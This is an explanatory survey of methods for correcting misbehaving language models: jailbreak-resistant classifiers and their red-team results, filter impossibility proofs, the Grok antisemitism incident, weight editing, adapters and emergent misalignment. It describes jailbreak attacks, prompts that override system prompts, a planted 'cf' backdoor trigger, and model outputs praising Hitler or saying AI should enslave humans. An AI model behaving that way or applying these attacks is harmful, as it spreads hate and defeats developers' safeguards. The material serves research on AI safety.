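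In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of four systems, a serious weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost relative to the oldest | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
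| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system. If the oldest system added roughly 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest adds less than 1%.

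The other gains are less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious weaknesses, so finding only one could be partly luck. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the new system's rate is about a third lower.

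A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 blocked outputs per million. If 95 of those were the bad outputs in the example above, the filter would have blocked 405 good ones instead of 9,999. Developers can therefore greatly reduce false alarms, at least for a well-defined subject they have worked on for years.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some models have no effective input filter. They assume that the filter has much less computing time than the model, since a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, problems that are quick to set but need a fixed amount of work to solve. One such problem is to calculate

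$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square the number $t$ times in succession. If the model has time for $t$ steps and the filter does not, there can be harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones.

Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists by constructing one that solves these puzzles and acts on the result. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed only theoretical. This is a reason to distrust any claim that a filter is perfect, but it doesn't show how often a filter around an ordinary chatbot will fail.

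Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It needs a different assumption, that no efficient procedure can recognise harm from the output. In the proof, what counts as harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not apply to filtering banned words. It is more relevant to their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

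Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. Their proof depends on a weaker filter being unable to repeat some of the model's calculation. A probe is partly inside the model and uses the results of that calculation, so it does not have to repeat it. The proof therefore does not show that a probe must fail, though it could fail for other reasons.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied prompts and instructions. They treat a model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

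$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the ill-behaved part's share before any prompt. A prompt changes the shares, much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Let $\beta$ be a lower limit on how strongly an average sentence from $P_-$ favours that part over the other. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any $\alpha$ above zero there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as $P_-$, with a length in sentences of

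$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the remaining difference in behaviour. The logarithm makes suppression weak protection. If $\beta$ is 5, making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by only $\log(1000)/5$, or about 1.4 sentences.

A system prompt also gives limited protection. Using Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that roughly two or three more sentences of user prompt are enough to offset each sentence of system prompt. In their test of Llama 2 13B chat, the default system prompt delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence. They could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used models trained to behave badly as stand-ins for $P_-$.

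The proof of this theorem requires a part of the mixture that stays ill-behaved whatever text comes before it. Wolf and colleagues assume that language models contain such a part and offer indirect evidence for it. Giving bad output a small probability, as models do for almost any string of words, is not enough. The theorem covers only what the model generates, so a separate filter may still block the output.

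The result also does not favour retraining over patching. It applies to any finished model with $\alpha$ above zero, including one trained from scratch. It would stop applying only if the ill-behaved part were removed, whether by retraining or by a patch.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok in its public instructions, over the 4 July weekend in 2025, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On the night of 7 July, a software update also brought back some old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler until xAI disabled it, 16 hours after the update.

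xAI tested the instructions by removing parts of them, and blamed three passages from the old set. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, one told Grok to reply "just like a human", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company concluded that these lines made Grok echo extremist users, and it deleted the code that had added them.

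If the instructions caused the fault, deleting them was a complete repair. Two critics, neither of whom could examine the weights, doubted that the instructions were the whole cause. Before xAI published its findings, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a likelier explanation. He would have tried to prevent hateful answers in post-training, or at least with a filter. Ian Bicking, whom Willison (2025) quotes, objected that a small change to the prompt cannot make other companies' models express Nazi views. On this view, the weights already contained the behaviour, and deleting the instructions only stopped prompting it.

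The *New York Times* measured how far instructions alone could move Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Changing a few sentences in the prompt had shifted most of the answers, but some moved away from the direction Musk wanted.

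Grok 4, a new version released that month, often searched X for Musk's posts when users asked for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the war in Gaza, though no instruction told it to. xAI responded with another instruction, which Willison reproduces, that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. A further line told Grok not to trust websites about its own identity, because it had found a meme about "MechaHitler" when asked for its surname. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that line.

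The company did not regard the new instruction about Musk's views as a lasting fix. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that the revised system prompt included the statement "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Musk gave a similar explanation for Grok's swings between political extremes in a post of 12 July, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was entering at the level of the foundation model. He also promised a better foundation model in that post, so his remark is weak evidence about what a more careful instruction could have done.

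## Editing selected weights

A weight edit becomes part of the model, so it needs no separate filter or instruction, and anyone who downloads the edited model gets the repaired version. Most research on such edits concerns single facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, because it is easy to check whether the model's answer has changed.

### A matrix as a memory

A feed-forward block expands its input into a long vector, $k$, and then compresses $k$ with a second matrix, $W$. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated $W$ as a store of keys and values. The vector $k$ is the key, and the product $Wk$ is the value, which the block adds to the residual stream. When a model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key at the last token of "Space Needle" represents the tower, and the value contains what the model has learned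 about it, including that it is in Seattle.

One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values are the columns of $V$, storing them means choosing $W$ so that $WK$ is as close as possible to $V$. All the pairs share the entries of $W$, so a change meant for one pair can disturb the others. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), calculates the change that gives one key a new value while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible.

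### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves all its internal states. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so the model loses track of the subject and usually answers wrongly. The third run has the noise too, but the researcher puts back one saved state, at one token and one layer. The effect of that state is

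$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noise, state restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

where $P(o)$ is the probability of the right answer. A large value means that the restored state carried information on which the answer depends.

They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. On average, the right answer had a probability of 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% with the noise. Putting back just one state, the one for the subject's last token at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss.

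That state is a running total, however, so it includes whatever the earlier layers have added. To find out which blocks had added the fact, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of individual blocks and groups of blocks. Restoring a single feed-forward block's output generally had a negligible effect. Restoring ten neighbouring feed-forward blocks together recovered 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention blocks at the same token recovered 1.6. Causal tracing therefore pointed to a range of middle layers. Editing just one of them relied on the further conjecture that any of these layers could hold any fact.

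### Solving for the change

The edit needs a key and a new value. Meng and colleagues computed the key $k_*$ by running the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averaging the long vectors at the last token of the name. They then used gradient descent, on a vector instead of the weights, to find the value $v_*$, a block output that makes the model predict the new answer, for example Paris. A second term in the loss helps preserve the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is.

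The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should fit the old pairs as well as it can and map the edited key exactly to its new value:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that training has already made $W$ the best fit to the old pairs, which implies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The constraint adds one term to this equation, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

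$$\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ gives the edit:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the value the developer wants and the value the matrix now gives. The denominator scales the change so that it adds exactly that gap to the matrix's output for the edited key. $C$ measures how strongly the stored keys point along each direction. Nobody has a list of the keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. A low-rank adapter can have the same form, but a developer finds its values by training.

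### How much reaches other keys

For any other key $k$, the edit moves the output by a fraction of the same gap:

$$(\hat{W} - W)k = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Suppose for simplicity that $C$ is the identity matrix, so that the stored keys use all directions equally, and that all keys have length 1. The fraction is then the cosine of the angle between the two keys. An unrelated key at cosine 0.6 to the edited one receives 60% of the change. If the edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the layer's output for another tower with such a key gets 60% of the same shift toward Paris. Whether the model's answer for that tower changes depends on how strongly it favoured the old one. Some overlap between keys is unavoidable when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

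Estimating $C$ from real text reduces the leakage for common keys. Suppose the unrelated key occurs so often that $C$ is ten times as large in its direction as in all others. The fraction then falls from 60% to $0.06/0.676$, or about 9%. Leakage falls much less for rare keys because they hardly appear in the sampled text.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", which the model could not already have learned. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each to a fresh copy. The new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case with the original wording, and in 96.4% of cases with other wordings. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the right answer was still more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the same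 statement succeeded just as often, but the score for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

These are good results for a single fact, though the measure is lenient. A model that gives Paris a probability of 2% and Seattle 1% counts as edited, even if it would usually write something else. On average, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points with the original wording, but by only 62.7 with other wordings. Fifteen volunteers who compared longer texts from edited models found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The automatic scores had not shown this loss of fluency.

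### Dividing an edit among several layers

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended ROME to edit thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, divides each change among several layers so that no single matrix has to change much. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights, they used layers 3 to 8, the range they had identified by causal tracing.

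For each fact $i$, gradient descent first finds a state $z_i$ that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the present state $h_i$ at the last of these layers. The six layers must then supply the gap between $z_i$ and $h_i$ together. MEMIT starts with the lowest and assigns layer $l$ the share

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i}{L - l + 1}$$

where $L$ is the last layer of the range. Layer 3 takes a sixth of the gap. Editing it changes the input to every later layer, so the algorithm runs the model again before it gives layer 4 a fifth of what remains. If every layer delivers its share exactly, all six contribute equally. Layer 8 takes whatever is left, including any shortfall from the other five.

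Within each layer, MEMIT inserts all the new pairs at once:

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the shares the layer has to add for them. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how much the old pairs count relative to the new ones.

ROME makes the new value exact, whereas MEMIT balances the new fact against the old ones. With a single new key $k$, MEMIT's formula makes a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the requested change, where $q = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$. If $q$ is 4, it makes 80% of the change. Raising $\lambda$ lowers $q$, which preserves the old facts better but makes less of the requested change.

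Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 false statements into GPT-J in one batch. Afterwards, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with the original wording and in 88.6% with other wordings. For similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the share of cases in which the correct answer was more probable fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. The model's text remained about as varied as before. Fine-tuning on the same statements succeeded equally often with the original wording, but it ruined the model's ability to write. Fine-tuning took about half an hour, while MEMIT took more than seven hours. Meng and colleagues expected to shorten that by computing the states $z_i$ in parallel.

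### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen using causal tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that where tracing locates a fact has little to do with where editing it succeeds. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact at that layer.

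The strength of a fact's trace at a layer barely predicted how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that nearly every edit worked, which left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success by other wordings or by the effect on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another way of locating facts. They also tried other tasks, including erasing a fact, where its location ought to matter most. Tracing added at most about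 1.5 percentage points to the explained variance there. It added the most, about 3 points, in an artificial task that used the same kind of noisy input as causal tracing.

The earlier agreement between tracing and editing came from averages over many facts, which favoured the early to middle layers for both methods. But a developer who wants to change a particular fact gains nothing by editing layer 20 instead of layer 6, even if that fact's trace is strongest at layer 20.

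Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that the model gathers over five or ten others. They summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose three layers each add 2 units in favour of "basketball" when the model reads Michael Jordan's name. If an edit makes a fourth layer add 10 units in favour of "baseball", then "baseball" outweighs "basketball" by 10 to 6, although the three original contributions are still there.

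The explanation is not settled. In the ROME study, Meng and colleagues cited a finding that a transformer's layers can be swapped with little effect. Hase and colleagues pointed out that rearranging the layers usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They left the question to later work.

The result weakens the argument that a behaviour found in many layers needs retraining. If a developer can change a fact by editing a layer that seems not to store it, a local edit may also change such a behaviour. The edit would have to outweigh the contributions of the other layers without changing the model's responses to other inputs.

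A successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found the mechanism behind a behaviour, though they often treat it as confirmation. In GPT-J, edits succeeded at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25. If a successful edit proved that a fact was stored at the edited layer, every fact would have to be stored at all eight. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the original fact has been removed. In the basketball example, the old contributions to the answer remain, and they could determine it again if later training weakened the edit.

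### Consequences the edit leaves alone

A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would also conclude that its visitors now pay in euros. An editing method that changes one key has no way to work out such consequences. Cohen and colleagues tested edited models on these consequences in 2023 and found that the models often gave the old answers.

Even the reverse of an edited fact needs its own edit. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". This is unsurprising because the new value appears when the model forms the Space Needle's key, and a question that mentions only Seattle produces a different key.

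When an edit does change what a model writes about related facts, the new claims may be made up. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Neither claim follows from the edit, though both are plausible for someone who worked in medicine.

This matters more for faults in behaviour than for facts. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop flattering its users wants the change to apply in thousands of situations that nobody listed. Such an edit needs the same kind of generalisation that produced Curie's vaccine.

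### Many edits in sequence

Edits that are harmless one at a time can damage a model when they accumulate. Meng and colleagues applied ROME repeatedly to the same copy of GPT-J. ROME performed well up to 10 edits and began to deteriorate at 32. In a separate test, they inserted 10,000 true facts. The model's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%, and it answered only 21% of the edited questions correctly, fewer than before the editing.

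A simple calculation suggests how small side effects can add up over many edits. If each edit shifts the output for an unrelated key by 1% of the size of a typical edit, in a random direction, the total shift after 100 edits is about $\sqrt{100} \times 1\% = 10\%$. After 10,000 edits it is about 100%, as large as a deliberate edit. The total grows faster if the shifts tend to point the same way, which is likely when many edits concern similar subjects. ROME's derivation also assumes that $W$ is the best fit to the stored pairs, and each edit makes that a little less true.

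MEMIT did much better, with 96.7% of the 10,000 true facts correct and almost no loss on unrelated questions. But it made all the edits together, so it could balance them against one another. Corrections to a model in use arrive over months, so a developer would have to apply them in many batches. Papers such as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) study this problem in MEMIT and similar editors.

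The choice of test affects how serious the damage looks. MEMIT's accuracy hardly changed on unrelated questions in the test with true facts, but fell by almost 10 points on similar subjects in the test with false facts. The unrelated questions cover a very wide range of topics, so few of their keys lie close to an edited key.

### Attempts to protect everything else

If leakage causes the damage, one solution is to choose edits that do not leak. AlphaEdit (2024) restricts each edit to directions that the keys for existing knowledge hardly use. In the example above, with two keys of length 1 at cosine 0.6, the edit would use only the part of the edited key that is perpendicular to the other key, which has length 0.8. The edited key would still get its full new value and the other key's value would not change, but the weight change would have to be 25% larger.

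The larger change may affect keys that nobody thought to protect. The method also needs unused directions. If the protected keys fill the whole space, no edit can leave them all unaffected, so in practice the developer has to ignore directions that the keys use only slightly. The approach is still reasonable because keys cluster, but the sample of keys limits how well it protects them.

AlphaEdit also treats a feed-forward matrix as a memory for facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tests it alongside ROME, MEMIT and PMET on a toy transformer with two layers, after checking that the editors' assumptions about facts hold in that model. The check used causal tracing on 100 prompts. The first layer scored higher than the second, so the experiments edited the first. Given Hase and colleagues' findings in GPT-J, the score is better evidence about where information passes through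 than about where to edit.

Another reply is to change as little as possible. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, edited image classifiers, for instance to recognise vehicles on snow, and then tested them on blurred or otherwise altered pictures. Every editing method made the classifiers less robust, but methods that changed only a small part of the network could preserve more of their robustness. Brown and colleagues also tried stopping partway between the old weights $W$ and the edited weights $W'$:

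$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)W + \alpha W'$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on the edited task generally rose and accuracy on the original task fell. A developer can choose $\alpha$ to balance the two, but the edit usually still lowers accuracy on the original task.

Malik (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, trained a second network to adjust the weights of one layer, rather than calculating the edit with a formula. The second network was rewarded for reducing the fault while preserving the first network's other abilities. One test aimed to make a classifier of handwritten digits forget the digit 7. Its accuracy on sevens fell from about 90% to 0%, and its accuracy on the other digits rose slightly, from 92.8% to 93.5%. In another test, a detector of toxic comments had learned to treat words such as "black" as signs of toxicity. After the edit, its accuracy on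 a test set designed to expose this bias rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary comments fell by less than one percentage point.

The second result is more informative because the bias is a behaviour, not a single fact. The edit reduced the bias with little effort but left most of the errors, much as Arachne did with misclassified photographs. Both networks were very small, and Malik considers editing all the layers of a network this way infeasible for now.

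### From facts to toxic language

A fact has a subject, and the subject supplies a key. Toxic language has no single subject, so an editor must find something that toxic inputs have in common. Beniwal and Singh, whose edits to feed-forward and attention blocks showed that active components are not always the right ones to change, used averages. For each layer they selected, they calculated the average input to the block's last matrix over toxic texts, $\mu_T$, and over neutral ones, $\mu_N$. The edit subtracts the difference whenever an input resembles the toxic average:

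$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,\frac{\delta\,\mu_T^\top}{\|\mu_T\|^2}, \qquad \delta = \mu_T - \mu_N$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. In feed-forward blocks, where the inputs to this matrix are longer than its outputs, the method first passes $\delta$ through $W$. The full formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.

This is a rank-one edit like ROME's, with $\mu_T$ as the key, but without the matrix $C$ that protects common keys. Beniwal and Singh reason that neutral inputs are perpendicular to $\mu_T$ and so pass through unchanged. That is doubtful, because their neutral texts paraphrased the toxic ones and share most of their meaning and grammar. A neutral input with the same length as $\mu_T$ and a cosine of 0.6 to it would receive 60% of the correction. At strength 20, that is $20 \times 0.6 = 12$ times $\delta$, before the method's optional limit on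 the size of each change.

The table gives results for edits to feed-forward blocks. The third column shows the change in the share of replies that one safety classifier, PolyGuard, classified as unsafe. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. At a perplexity of 30, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Layers edited and strength | Change in unsafe replies | Perplexity before and after |
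|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 layers, strength 2 | −3.4 points | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 layers, strength 5 | −5.6 points | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama | 10 layers, strength 2 | −14.8 points | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10 layers, strength 5 | −6.6 points | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 layers, strength 20 | +21 points | 29.9 → 1,744.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 layers, strength 20 | −39.8 points | 22.2 → 9,297.4 |

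Mild edits helped Gemma and the two Llama models without raising perplexity much. The table shows strong edits to ten layers for two models, and both became unusable. Llama's unsafe replies fell to zero only because it had stopped producing coherent text, so a developer who looked only at the toxicity score would have chosen the worst edit in the table. The same setting made Gemma's toxicity score worse.

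Beniwal and Singh attribute the collapse to changes that compound from layer to layer. The order of the calculation may contribute. MEMIT runs the model again after editing each layer, but this method measures the averages for all the selected layers before editing any of them. By the time an input reaches the tenth edited layer, nine earlier edits have altered it, so the average that the tenth edit relies on may no longer describe toxic text.

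The largest real improvement came from gently editing ten layers in TinyLlama, so the number of edited layers is not in itself the problem. Even after that edit, PolyGuard flagged 29.8% of the replies as unsafe. The figures also depend heavily on the classifier. Before any editing, PolyGuard flagged 28.2% of Gemma's replies as unsafe, while a second classifier, LlamaGuard, flagged only 0.4%.

### Letting training choose the weights

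An editor can also use training to choose which weights to change. In *Neural Network Surgery*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) began by training all the weights. At intervals, they restored the original values of those that had changed least, until only a chosen number remained changed. They used this method to make a film-review classifier label any negative review positive if it contained the meaningless word "cf". Changing 1,000 of its 110 million weights was enough for this to work every time.

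When Zhang and colleagues changed 1,000 of the classifier's weights, its accuracy on normal reviews was 93.5%, almost the same as the 93.3% it reached when they changed all of them. But a model that gets 90 of 100 reviews right before and after an edit may fail on a different ten. The researchers therefore measured the correlation between the model's scores on individual reviews before and after, which is 1 if nothing has changed. It was 0.94 when they changed 1,000 weights and 0.70 when they trained all of them.

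The experiment inserted a behaviour by changing a few weights, but removing a behaviour may require changing more. Zhang and colleagues tested a repair by training a small dialogue model not to give offensive replies. They changed 5 million of its 22 million weights, and the share of offensive replies fell from 2.2% to zero. Training all the weights achieved the same. The quality of individual replies before and after training correlated more strongly with the partial change (0.39) than with the full one (0.31), but both correlations were low enough to show that the repairs had altered much more than the offensive replies.

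## Small adapters and the behaviours they can correct

Zhang and colleagues kept their repairs small by limiting how many weights could change. A low-rank adapter can change every entry of a matrix, but only in patterns that can be described with far fewer numbers than the matrix contains.

### What an adapter adds to a matrix

*LoRA* (2021) introduced the method because a separate, fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 for every task, each with 175 billion weights, would have been too expensive. The developer freezes an original weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and adds their product to it:

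$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ turns $n_{\text{in}}$ numbers into $n_{\text{out}}$ numbers, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $B$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, and the constant $\alpha$ sets its strength. Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

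The effect is easiest to follow at rank 1, where $A$ is a single row $a^\top$ and $B$ a single column $b$. For an input $x$, the adapter adds

$$\alpha\,(a^\top x)\,b$$

to the output of the matrix. The direction $b$ is the same for every input, and only the amount varies. A steering vector also adds one direction, but in a fixed amount. If $a^\top x$ hardly varies between inputs, a rank-1 adapter on a matrix that writes to the residual stream is practically a steering vector stored in the weights.

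An adapter of rank $r$ has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers per matrix, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% of that, and a rank-16 adapter has 131,072, or 0.8%.

On GPT-3, the method reduced the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. It saves less computation, because the calculation still has to pass forwards and backwards through the frozen weights. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, training an $N \times N$ matrix fully takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per token, and training a rank-$r$ adapter for it takes $2N^2 + 6Nr$. With $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, training the adapter takes 67% as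 many multiplications as full training.

### Rank and the number of layers

An adapter's rank limits the change to each matrix but not the number of matrices changed, so a developer can add a rank-1 adapter to every matrix in every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, these adapters contain about 3 million numbers in total, or 0.04% of the model, according to Thinking Machines. Together, they can affect the model's answers in much more varied ways than one rank-1 change can, because each layer can add a different vector under different conditions and the non-linear functions between layers process the results. An adapter is therefore not ruled out as a fix just because thirty layers contribute to the behaviour.

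Some adapters are large. At rank 256, adapters on all of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices have 700 million parameters, nearly 9% as many as the model itself. An adapter that size is hardly a patch, so a report that "LoRA fixed it" means little without the rank and the list of adapted matrices.

The placement of adapters can matter more than their size. The original recommendation was to adapt only the attention matrices. When Thinking Machines compared placements, attention adapters of rank 256 (250 million parameters) learned worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128 (240 million). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones didn't help further. Thinking Machines suggest that the feed-forward blocks matter more because they hold most of the weights and so largely determine how the outputs respond to a small training step. If an attention-only adapter fails to correct a fault, the cause may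 therefore be its placement, and full retraining may not be needed.

### How much an adapter can learn

Early comparisons suggested that low rank was a serious handicap. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 pairs of prompts and answers in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining in the other. Adapters learned less of the new material but forgot less of what the model could already do, which suits a repair even though it is a drawback when teaching a new subject. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) found that adapters leave strong new directions in the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not, even when both methods score alike on the target task.

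Thinking Machines repeated the comparison with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best step size for each setup. The best step size for an adapter was about ten times the best for full fine-tuning, so using the same one for both would have put one method at a disadvantage. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, adapters with enough rank learned as well as full fine-tuning. When the data exceeded an adapter's capacity, the adapter kept learning but more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. Adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning in some cases when each update used many examples, and a higher rank did not help.

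A rough estimate suggests that small adapters can store more information than a typical repair requires. Thinking Machines cite evidence that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimate that memorising ordinary training text takes at most about 1 bit per token. At that rate, 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each contain at most about 1.8 million bits, whereas rank-1 adapters on all of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices could store about 6 million. The storage figure comes from artificial data and very long training, so a real adapter may hold less, but a repair with 500 examples would need at most about 150,000 bits.

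Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity. With one reward at the end of each answer, the model receives roughly 1 bit of information per answer. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, for a total of about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning.

Adapters therefore rarely fail to correct a behaviour because they lack capacity. It is harder to know whether the correction will carry over to situations missing from the examples. Neither comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning tested this, because both measured how well models learned new tasks rather than how well they stopped an unwanted behaviour.

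### A narrow task with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a good test because the behaviour appears in many situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, with no comment or warning. On new requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected from its training data.

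It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, offered illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues sampled answers to eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o grade them for harm and coherence. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

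Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. The behaviour did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing such requests. Betley and colleagues therefore think the intention implied by the examples matters more than the code itself.

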